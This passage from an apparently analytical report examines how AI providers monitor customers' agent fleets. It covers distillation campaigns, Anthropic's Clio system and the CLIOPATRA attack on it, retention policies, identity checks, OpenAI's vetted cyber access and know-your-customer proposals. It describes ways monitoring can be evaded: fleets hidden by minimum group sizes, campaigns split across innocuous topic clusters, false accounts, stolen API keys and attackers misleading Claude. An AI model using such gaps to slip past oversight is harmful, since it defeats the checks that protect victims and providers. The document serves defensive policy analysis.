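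But sharing threat intelligence also spreads mistakes. A university group that one provider wrongly takes for a front could lose access to every leading model in the same week. Toner warned the Senate that many ways of clamping down on distillation would probably flag legitimate users too, and academics who distil models are obvious candidates. She still favours sharing, partly because it also helps against other kinds of misuse. The risk is much smaller if providers share evidence, such as addresses and card details, and each investigates for itself before cutting anyone off, than if they share a blacklist.

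Anthropic sees antitrust rules as an obstacle to sharing information with other AI companies. One reason for those rules is that companies that agree on which customers to refuse can use the agreement to shut out a rival. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, Music Business Worldwide reports, citing Bloomberg.

In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned of industrial-scale campaigns that let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), the security writer Tom Uren called this "a little governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese developers. Anthropic's figures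 for the following three months support his doubt.

### A provider judging its own case

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations. In September, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests made outside business hours. Alibaba did not immediately respond either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

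The Chinese government's denials do not explain the accounts. The Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that officials had already rejected an American claim in July that Moonshot had built its main model with Anthropic's technology, and had insisted that China's AI industry had progressed independently.

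Critics have questioned Anthropic's motives. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, who accuses the company of trying to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it. Tian used to work for SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months later, so he is hardly neutral. But Anthropic does have a lot at stake. Cheaper models built on Claude's answers could take its customers while it prepares to sell shares to the public. Music publishers are also suing it for allegedly training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. That makes it awkward for Anthropic to call unlicensed training theft, though it doesn't affect whether someone opened 24,000 accounts under false names.

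Anthropic has a policy interest too. It has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) noted, and it used the campaigns to defend those restrictions in its February post. It argued that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models, and so should not count as evidence that the restrictions have failed. Toner finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but says public information doesn't show how much they gain from it. She thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Anthropic said in September that its own research had found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it reported the result without the experiments.

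The security argument is that distilled models gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone could then use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic says this can happen even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. Zhipu's interest in hacking skills gives the argument some support. But a model that Zhipu trained on its own would also lack Claude's safeguards. Distillation adds to the danger by making such a model better or available sooner, so the argument depends on how much it does either, which Toner says no outsider can measure.

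Other organisations have reported similar activity. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024, and Google has documented attempts against its own models. These companies share Anthropic's commercial interest, so their reports are less independent than they look. The US agencies' warning in September is more useful evidence. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies named five of the seven companies Anthropic accused, as well as StepFun, which Anthropic did not accuse. This suggests that the agencies did not rely only on Anthropic's findings, though the US government is also a rival of China.

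How much proof Anthropic needs depends on what it wants to do. It can fairly close an account opened with a stolen credit card without proving that the user works for Alibaba or is training a model. The objection that Anthropic is the sole judge has little force there, except when it mistakes a legitimate customer for part of a network. Penalties against a named company require much more proof, because they depend on who ran the accounts and why. Anthropic has published its conclusions about both, but very little of the underlying data.

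Anthropic has a reason to withhold some of its evidence, since resellers could learn what to change from a list of the addresses and metadata that exposed the accounts. Toner's testimony suggests that a neutral auditor could inspect sensitive information about AI development in general inside the company, under a confidentiality agreement. An auditor could check a sample of Anthropic's attributions in the same way, and could also count how many of the banned accounts belonged to people who had nothing to do with distillation.

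## Clio, a system for studying customers' use in aggregate

To trace the distillation networks, Anthropic had to examine what people typed, including people who did not know that Claude was answering them. A provider would intrude less if it could notice unusual patterns without employees reading conversations, and Anthropic built Clio partly to make this possible. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Claude reads a large sample of conversations and staff see only descriptions of what groups of conversations have in common. The paper compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what the public searches for but not who searched for what.

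Anthropic still uses Clio and has extended it. In February 2026 it published a study that used the same methods to examine agents. That spring it let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes this work. In August Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

### From a conversation to a category

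Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with a public collection of chats. In one, someone asked how to stop a training program from using so much of a graphics chip.

1. A small, cheap Claude model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted and in which language. Its instructions forbid names, places, contact details and every other proper noun. The chip question became a request for help with reducing chip use while adapting a language model.
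2. Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so summaries about similar things get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts them into groups. It chooses a set of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
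4. A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from each group and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description, again without private details. The chip question landed in a group about technical guidance on developing language models.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group that could identify a person, a small community or a particular organisation.
6. Claude arranges the remaining groups into a hierarchy. At the top level, the chip question came under explaining concepts and solving problems "across diverse fields".

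An analyst can browse the hierarchy but not the conversations underneath it. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at the prices of the time, so a provider could afford to use Clio on much of its traffic.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known subjects in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right one of 20 headings, where guessing would have got 5% right. A second test, on harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, is more relevant to a provider looking for misuse. In that test, Clio put 84% of the conversations under the right one of 18 headings. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

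They also checked 200 real conversations by hand and found that 96% of the summaries were accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some topics out. In those cases Claude usually kept the more harmful request, which is useful to a safety team but gives a slightly unfair picture of the user.

To test privacy, a model graded 5,000 real conversations on how easily someone could identify the people or organisations in them. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information. The share fell to 1.5% after the first summary, and none of the final group descriptions contained any private information. The model had correctly graded 98% of 1,237 prepared examples.

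Anthropic ran all of these tests itself, but outsiders have since tested the system too. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of the three outside studies. They failed, but they linked one group to a popular open-source program, because many people used it and the group's description kept some of its wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group "substantially".

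Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success in *CLIOPATRA*. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own machines, using invented medical conversations mixed with real public chats. Their attacker already knew a few facts about the target and could plant conversations in the data. The attacker learned the target's medical history from the published descriptions in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when claiming to have found it. The attack succeeded less often on larger collections of conversations.

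Anthropic acknowledged the risk but considers such an attack impractical on the real system. It announces a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations, and Claude's traffic is so large that a random sample would include few of them. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study in advance, and that malicious actors reportedly already send Claude millions of conversations. The distillation networks support the second point. Ordinary users probably have little to fear from such attacks today, but Clio's privacy depends on attacks being difficult, and it lacks the mathematical guarantees that some newer systems offer.

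### One operator with a thousand agents

The minimum group size protects people with unusual problems, but it can also hide a fleet. Suppose Clio keeps only groups with at least 100 conversations from at least 50 accounts (the figures are made up). An operator uses one account to run 1,000 agents that look for flaws in hospital software, producing 10,000 conversations. These conversations might form a large, distinctive group, but Clio would discard it because it came from a single account. If they looked like ordinary security work, Clio would instead put them in a larger group of such conversations, and the analyst still would not learn about the operator.

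If the same operator spread the work over thousands of false accounts, as the distillation networks did, the group would easily pass the test, and the analyst would see it as something many people use Claude for. Because the rule treats each account as a person, a fleet is harder to see when its operator is open about being one customer than when the operator lies. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum, which will protect individuals better but also hide even larger fleets.

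Anthropic avoids this problem by running Clio differently for safety work. Tamkin and colleagues say that these runs use neither the minimum group sizes nor the final privacy check, and that the results can be linked back to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff can see the results. If a group looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team can read conversations flagged for breaking Anthropic's rules. Because the safety runs are meant to find particular customers, the promise in Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that Clio never analyses "any specific individual or customer's behavior" can be true only of the research runs.

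The privacy tests therefore provide little evidence about the version of Clio that would be most useful against a malicious fleet. That version protects privacy mostly through Anthropic's rules about who may look at the data.

The safety runs found coordinated activity. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search keywords on the same topic, to create web spam that would rank well in search engines. None of these conversations broke the rules individually. In another case, accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and a third involved reselling access to Claude. Some of the accounts varied their wording enough to defeat software that looks for repeated text, but Clio still grouped them because it compares meanings. Anthropic investigated the accounts by hand before removing them, and does not ban anyone automatically based on a Clio group.

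Tamkin and colleagues don't report how large these networks were, or how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent. They also keep secret how many groups Clio creates, because an abuser could use that number to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. They acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Clio also has a weakness that matters more for agents than for spam: it groups conversations by subject. The spammers' requests all had the same subject, but the agents in the 2025 espionage campaign were scanning servers, testing passwords and sorting documents, so Clio could have put their sessions in three groups, each full of legitimate work. An investigator would need to group the sessions by account first and then work out what they accomplished together.

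Clio can help legitimate operators too. When Anthropic compared Clio's groups of conversations with the output of its safety classifiers, it found harmless conversations that the classifiers often flagged, including résumé advice, the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and programming questions about security or networking. Wrongly flagging security questions is bad for honest security firms, and Anthropic had to notice the mistake before it could correct it.

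### A study of agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applied similar methods to agents. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API and had Claude score each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent seemed to act without human direction. They studied Claude Code separately because Anthropic runs that product itself and can follow a session from start to finish.

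Most of the findings about API use were reassuring. About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering.

Claude sometimes mislabeled calls as involving a person when nobody was involved, so 73% is best read as an upper limit. People appeared to have some part in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws.

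In Claude Code, the typical stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest stretch in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving everything to stepping in when something goes wrong. Knowing when to step in is hard with one agent in a terminal and much harder with a thousand.

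We can learn less about fleets from the study than the size of its sample suggests. Anthropic says it has "no reliable way" to connect separate API requests into the session of one agent. Anthropic can see the conversation history that arrives with a tool call, but not how that call fits into a longer job. If the retailer in the earlier example sends 5,000 requests in an afternoon, the study cannot show whether they came from 200 agents or from five. Anthropic's investigators have reconstructed whole hacking campaigns, but only for a few suspicious accounts.

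The researchers also could not tell which actions were real. In one of the riskiest groups, agents built hidden ways to steal API keys and disguised them as normal features. Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests. It could not check whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, or whether a customer's employee later reviewed an agent's work.

The minimum group size also applied here, and according to a footnote, tasks performed by only a few customers "will not surface". Because the researchers sampled tool calls and not customers, a single operator's large fleet would count heavily in the overall percentages, but the description of what its agents were doing might be missing.

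### Zero data retention

This kind of analysis doesn't cover operators with zero data retention, because Anthropic keeps none of their conversations. Customers have to request this arrangement through the sales team, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and Anthropic decides who gets it. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio excludes trusted organisations with such agreements, and they also mention this exclusion when discussing safety investigations.

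"Zero" is a slight exaggeration, because Anthropic may still store content when it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Those results might show that an account had triggered 40 warnings about network scanning in a week. But without the text, an investigator could not tell whether the customer was attacking someone, testing its own network or setting off false alarms.

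The arrangement does not cover consumer plans. According to Anthropic, it also excludes Claude Managed Agents, which stores transcripts until the customer deletes them. An operator that wants no conversations stored has to run its agents itself.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) says this is because some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden question, can be detected only by comparing many requests. The company now keeps prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days and then deletes them, unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged content, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot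 alter.

Large customers objected to this. In September, Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It developed the compromise with more than 100 customers, and the monitoring data now sits in cloud storage that the customer controls. Customers can also choose to hold the encryption keys and to have fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, as The Stack reported in *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models*.

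By late November, the default retention period was still 30 days for these models, which by then included Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. But according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications until the new system is ready for them. Anthropic still checks their requests as they arrive and can withdraw this option if someone misuses it.

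Letting trusted companies opt out is reasonable, since a hospital group is unlikely to be running a hacking campaign. But the exemption applies to an account, so it also covers criminals who steal the account's key. ShinyHunters affiliates stole a customer's key, and if that customer had been on zero retention, Anthropic would have had much less to investigate.

Storing the records in the customer's own cloud would help in that case, because the customer would have them and would want to find the thieves. It would work badly if the customer were the culprit. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that companies will be able to decide who reviews flagged activity. A dishonest operator could pick an employee who would protect it, so the arrangement depends on how well Anthropic judges which customers are eligible.

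### The objection to reading content

Companies give agents their source code, contracts, legal problems and unannounced products. The provider that receives all this may also be a competitor, as the mathematicians in the dispute with OpenAI discovered. Removing names does not entirely solve the problem, because a provider could still notice that thousands of customers are building the same kind of software and then build it itself. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can also help Anthropic improve its own product.

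Customers' data also includes other people's information, as did the requests that Moonshot forwarded. A clinic that uses agents to summarise medical records can accept the provider's terms, but it then accepts a risk on behalf of its patients.

Finally, even an honest and careful provider that keeps a month of an operator's requests can be forced to hand them over, or can have them stolen. Not storing the requests avoids both risks. Journalists, opposition parties and others with good reason to fear a government therefore cannot rely on a provider's promise about what its own staff will do.

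Defenders of monitoring reply that a machine reading a conversation differs from an employee reading it. Clio shows staff a description of a large group. Even in safety work, software can do most of the reading so that a person reads only a tiny part, as on Anthropic's internal platform. A company that refused to use software this way would still have to respond to reports of abuse, and it might have employees read whole accounts or ban people on weaker evidence.

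This addresses the worry about curious employees well. It addresses the worry about competition less well, because aggregate information can be commercially valuable. It does almost nothing to protect operators from the state, because a court can order the company to hand over stored conversations, however few employees were allowed to read them. Deletion helps with that, and the 30-day limit means that most operators have only a month of work at risk, but Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for longer. If a classifier mistakes a security researcher for a criminal, the researcher therefore leaves a longer record than other customers, made up of the conversations most likely to interest the police.

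### Disclosure to the authorities

Anthropic distinguishes legal demands for content, such as a search warrant for someone's prompts, from demands for basic account information, such as a name and email address, for which a subpoena may be enough. In an emergency, it may disclose data without a warrant or subpoena. One of its reports on government requests lists no emergency requests and seven preservation requests, which are requests to keep data the company might otherwise delete.

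Anthropic's current consumer privacy policy took effect on July 8, 2026. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a website that covers technology compliance, the policy lets the company share users' conversations with law enforcement based on its own "good faith belief". If so, Anthropic can sometimes act on its own judgement instead of waiting for a court.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the July changes apply only to the Free, Pro and Max plans. Operators who run fleets through the API have commercial contracts, so this clause should not affect them. It would affect someone who runs a few coding agents on a personal subscription and is less likely than a fleet operator to have a lawyer.

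There is a decent case for such a clause. Criminals with agents can take over a company's systems within hours, and a provider that had to wait for a warrant could do little for the victim in that time. But good faith requires only that the company sincerely believes what it says, not that it has evidence that would persuade a judge to issue a warrant. Anthropic could sincerely mistake a penetration tester for an intruder and send the tester's transcripts to the police without breaking its policy. Telling the tester about the disclosure as soon as it was safe would at least give them a chance to show the contract authorizing the test.

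## Identity checks and questions about purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI now ask some customers to prove who they are, and OpenAI asks some of them what they plan to do. An identity check makes it harder for one operator to pose as many or to return after a ban, but the provider can't learn from a passport alone what the agents are for. A penetration tester can clear up a false alarm by showing the contract that permits the test, but only if the provider asks.

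### Claude's identity checks

Anthropic began checking some Claude users' identities in April 2026. The company's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three occasions for a check: when someone tries to use "certain capabilities", during routine "platform integrity checks", and as part of "other safety and compliance measures". These descriptions could cover almost anything, and ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic had not named the capabilities or estimated how many users would face a check.

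Users need a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents. The privacy policy that took effect on July 8 also covers "facial geometry templates", according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Software uses these facial measurements to match the selfie to the document.

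A contractor called Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it makes no copies and does not train models on them. It promises to disclose them to outsiders only in response to valid legal process. As written, that policy is stricter than the one for consumers' conversations, which Anthropic can reportedly share with the police on a "good faith belief".

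Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images but has not published the limit. Its spokesperson did not give TechCrunch one either, the Miami Herald reported. Roblox, another of Persona's clients, says it deletes users' images immediately. Anthropic has a stricter arrangement for checking ages. Its *Age assurance on Claude* says that a different contractor, Yoti, deletes the images as soon as it has checked them and reports only whether the user passed.

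Under Anthropic's privacy policy, users may "choose" to verify their identity, but the company doesn't say what happens if they refuse. Its spokesperson Thariq Shihipar said the checks were for a "small subset of users" whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Those users would presumably lose their accounts or stay restricted if they refused.

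People who fail the identity check get several attempts and can then ask Anthropic to review the case. Passing does not guarantee access. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed being under 18 and having created the account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban after verification. A programmer in Shanghai who completes the check to keep an account may therefore give Anthropic a reason to close it.

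### Whether the checks reach large fleets

Anthropic's July privacy policy changes do not cover Team, Enterprise or API customers, as PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reported and Anthropic confirms. If only the customers covered by the changes faced identity checks, the checks would miss the accounts through which most large fleets run. Someone running three coding agents on a personal subscription might then have to show a passport, while a company launching 10,000 agents through the API would not.

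But the privacy policy only governs how Anthropic handles certain people's data, so it doesn't settle whom Anthropic may check. Anthropic has since expanded its help page to cover "identity and business verification". Anyone verifying on behalf of an organisation must now give its legal name, address and registration number, along with their own ID and, if asked, a selfie. Anthropic doesn't restrict this to particular plans, so business customers can be checked too. However, it doesn't promise to check all of them, and an API customer could run a fleet for years without being asked to verify.

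API customers face much lighter questions at sign-up. Anthropic's *Add or update your Claude Console organization's tax or VAT ID* describes a form that asks for an address and, in some places, offers an optional field for a tax number. These details and a payment card are enough for billing, but they would do little to stop the resellers who opened thousands of accounts under false identities.

Anthropic asks suspected resellers and customers doing security work for more information. Other operators of API fleets are likely to face a check only after something looks odd. This spares most honest operators the trouble, but the check may come after the damage is done.

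### OpenAI's verification of organisations

OpenAI introduced its check for API customers a year earlier, in April 2025. An organisation could get access to advanced models by having someone show a government ID from a country that OpenAI's API supports, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The requirements have since grown. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for a registered name, address, tax or registration number and official documents, plus evidence that the person submitting them is authorised to do so. It may check these against public records. It also wants accurate information about the organisation's "activities or intended use of OpenAI".

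Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes large networks of false accounts more expensive. If a borrowed identity cost $20 (an invented price), verifying the 5,380 accounts in Anthropic's Moonshot case would cost about $108,000, and the 273 accounts in the Zhipu case less than $5,500. An AI developer could afford either, but the rule gives operators a reason to use fewer, busier accounts, which are easier to spot from their traffic.

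Organisations that fail the check keep the access they already had. The check therefore restricts only particular models and features, and an operator can keep running a fleet on other models without passing it.

In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), industry analyst Avivah Litan pointed out another gap in OpenAI's checks, which verified organisations but not their individual users. She said the threats called for profiling users as well. In a company of 5,000 people, the person who showed a passport might work in accounts and never have launched an agent. But profiling every employee would mean much more monitoring, and the company is often better placed to find out who misused its API key.

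### Vetted access to hacking abilities

OpenAI asks much more of people who want its models to help with security work that could also help an attacker. Its programme for them, called Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak, has two tiers. Members of the lower tier, Blue, get fewer refusals from the GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna models, but they need the higher tier, Red, to get fewer refusals from Astra.

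Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a hardware security key, a small device used to sign in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that members without one would go back to ordinary access. Organisations apply separately.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, requires applicants to describe their professional use of the models and be willing to answer more questions before and after approval. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists intended use among the factors in the company's decision, along with identity, risk and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. OpenAI says members may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Neither a passport nor a record of the agents'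 actions can show that they have this permission.

| Check | What the customer must prove | Does the provider ask about intended use? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, individuals | Identity, with a photo ID and possibly a selfie | Not among the listed requirements |
| Claude, organisations | Legal name, address and registration number, plus a representative's identity | Not among the listed requirements |
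| OpenAI, API organisations | Business details, a representative's identity, or both | It may |
| Daybreak, individuals | Identity, adulthood, a paid plan and a hardware key | It may |
| Daybreak, organisations | Details of the organisation, with more on request | Yes |

Daybreak also has some protection against thieves, who have defeated ordinary identity checks by using other people's accounts. The hardware key stops someone who has only stolen a password, but it does not protect an API key, which software sends without anyone signing in. Organisations that want GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, must also have their internet address on an approved list, so a thief would need to send requests from the customer's own network. If Anthropic had required this of the customer whose API key ShinyHunters affiliates stole, the affiliates would have had a much harder time using the key for three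 weeks.

OpenAI does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and it still blocks some requests from approved members. It also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts, and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

### What a declared purpose is worth

Asking operators about their purpose is useful for other reasons, but it will not catch a determined liar. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign misrepresented its work to Claude and would have done the same on a form.

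Asking operators to state their purpose may put off careless people. Someone who plans to have agents write to 50,000 strangers might not think of it as spam until they have to describe it under their own name. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that identity checks will deter some hacking, and questions about purpose could have a similar effect. However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures on how many people abandon an application or change their plans.

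The provider can also compare a declaration with the operator's later conduct. Suppose the retailer with 200 agents declares at sign-up that they will read prices on the public websites of 40 suppliers, at night, without logging in. They do that for three weeks, but in the fourth week they start visiting 300 other sites, where they list user accounts, try passwords and copy files.

1. The provider's software compares the sites in the agents' tool calls with the 40 on the list. No employee has to read the retailer's data to notice the difference.
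2. The provider blocks visits to the undeclared sites, lets the price comparison continue, and asks the retailer what has changed.
3. If the retailer knows nothing about the new work, someone has probably stolen its key. The provider replaces the key and keeps the customer.
4. If the retailer says that it now sells security tests, the provider asks who authorised them and contacts one of the site owners.
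5. If the retailer doesn't answer, or the site owner has never heard of it, the provider cuts it off.

The declaration makes the suspicious steps much more informative. In the earlier invented example, each suspicious step only tripled the odds that a fleet was malicious, so a provider had to see nine of them before the fleet was probably malicious. Fleets that really compare prices have almost no reason to try passwords. Suppose that, among fleets with this declared purpose, each step is 30 times as common in the malicious ones. Three steps then multiply the odds by 27,000, from 1 in 10,000 to 2.7 to one. As before, this assumes that the steps are independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but the provider could still act much earlier.

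A smarter attacker would declare penetration testing as its purpose, so its agents' steps would match the declaration. A provider should therefore ask security firms which systems they will test and who gave permission. An attacker who lists its real targets risks the provider calling one of them, and its first scan would contradict a false list. The 2025 group had roughly 30 targets, any of which could have exposed it. It could still have set up a sham client, kept its declared fleet busy there and attacked the real targets with a stolen key, but that would have taken more work and money than typing "authorised test" into a prompt.

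A declaration also makes it easier for the provider to justify a cut-off. An operator can dispute whether its activity looked suspicious, but a written list of 40 sites is harder to dispute. OpenAI mentions applicants' answers and attestations together with its terms for the cyber programme. Under the indemnification clause in those terms, a customer who breaks the rules must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties as a result, without the usual limits on liability. That is a serious risk for a real security firm, but not for a shell company with no assets.

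This works best for fleets with narrow jobs. A declared purpose of "software engineering" covers both Sumner's port of Bun and writing malware. A firm that rents out agents to its own customers can't predict what the agents will do. Even the retailer may add a supplier or start logging in to check stock, and a provider that treated every change like this as a violation would wrongly suspend many operators. The provider should let operators update a declaration in a minute, and question only changes that the declared business can't explain.

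Operators may also have good reasons not to describe their plans to a company that could compete with them, as the dispute over the fluid-motion proof showed. A provider can reduce this problem by asking about the agents' limits instead of the operator's goals. It can ask which sites the agents will visit and whether they will log in, spend money or contact strangers, without asking the retailer, for example, why it wants the prices.

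### Objections to showing a passport

Users complained about Anthropic's announcement on social media. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) quotes one who wrote on X, "We are living in 1984." These complaints don't show how many people are angry, and the objections vary in quality.

The objection about Persona's investors is fairly weak, because owning shares in a company does not give an investor access to its customers' passports. Founders Fund, the venture firm Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic, and Discord dropped Persona after Discord users complained. During that dispute, Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, said Thiel had no board seat and no role in the company's operations.

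The objection to storing biometric data is much stronger, because people can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. The Next Web reported that roughly 2,500 Persona files were accessible on a system authorised for US government use, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. Anthropic does need some record to recognise banned people who come back and to review appeals. But it could recognise them from a scrambled version of the document number and delete the images once the time for an appeal had passed. At the least, it could publish the limit it has set for Persona.

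Identity checks also end anonymity. Before a check, Anthropic may know a user only by an email address and a payment card. Afterwards, it can connect months of conversations to a passport, and a court can demand both. Forrester lists "easier and more accurate user correlation and activity tracking" among the benefits to Anthropic, but a journalist with a confidential source would see this as a drawback. Persona's custody of the images offers little protection because Anthropic can still access the records. Companies that run fleets lose less anonymity, since most already appear in public registers, but the employee who verifies the company has to hand over a personal document for the employer's benefit.

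Some honest people cannot pass an identity check, for example because they have no passport or have only a digital or temporary ID. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a solo developer described using a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese with an account in English. The developer said the system reported a mismatch and would not let them try again with a passport. Another developer, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical document and also lost the chance to retry. Nobody has checked these individual reports, but they fit OpenAI's rule that staff cannot override a verification result. The rule is hardest on small operators, because a large company can ask its account manager for help.

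Anthropic answers that the check gives flagged users who might otherwise be banned a way to keep their accounts. In the first invented example, a classifier flagged 9,999 legitimate fleets along with 99 malicious ones. Asking all of them for ID would be far kinder than cutting them all off, though it would leave a contractor holding nearly 10,000 innocent people's documents. Anthropic's answer does not cover everyone, because the company also reserves the right to check people who merely want to use certain capabilities.

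An identity check also works only when the suspicion is about identity. A passport is enough to clear someone whom Anthropic has mistaken for a reseller's false account, but a penetration tester mistaken for an intruder has to prove that they had permission. Anthropic's check has no step for submitting the contract, so the tester may have to wait for a ban and include it in the appeal.

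## Proposals for a legal duty to know the customer

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves whom to check, what to ask and what to do about customers who fail the checks. A law could set these rules for them and their competitors. The usual model is banking, where a know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires banks to establish who their customers are and watch for suspicious activity.

### From banking to computing

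The IRS, the federal tax agency, describes the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 as the first US law against money laundering. Under the Act and its amendments, banks must identify their customers, find out who really owns the companies that open accounts, keep records, and send reports to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). They file a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whatever the reason, and a suspicious activity report when they notice something that looks criminal.

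*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme for companies that rent out computing power. These companies would verify the identity of anyone renting enough to train a leading model, including the people who own or control a customer's business. They would ask in general terms what the computing power was for, watch for use that didn't fit the answer, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer (KYC) measures in AI before the paper was published.

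Egan and Heim also describe how the banking rules went wrong. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting duty for more than a decade, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting and evasion both rose sharply. Customers split their cash into deposits below $10,000, a practice called structuring that Congress has since made a crime.

The scheme also has a size threshold, but training suits one unusually well. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so only a handful of customers would have reached the proposed level in 2023. Egan and Heim expected nearly everyone else to fall far below it. The cloud company already counts chip-hours for billing, so it can measure a customer's total without reading any data. Fleets of agents have no such gap between large and small. The examples earlier in this report ranged from 64 agents to 30,000, and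 a retailer might run 200. Egan and Heim's proposal does not cover the use of finished models.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The US Commerce Department proposed a legal duty for cloud companies to know their customers in January 2024. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would apply to American companies that offer "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing resources on which customers can run software they choose.

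- Collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses.
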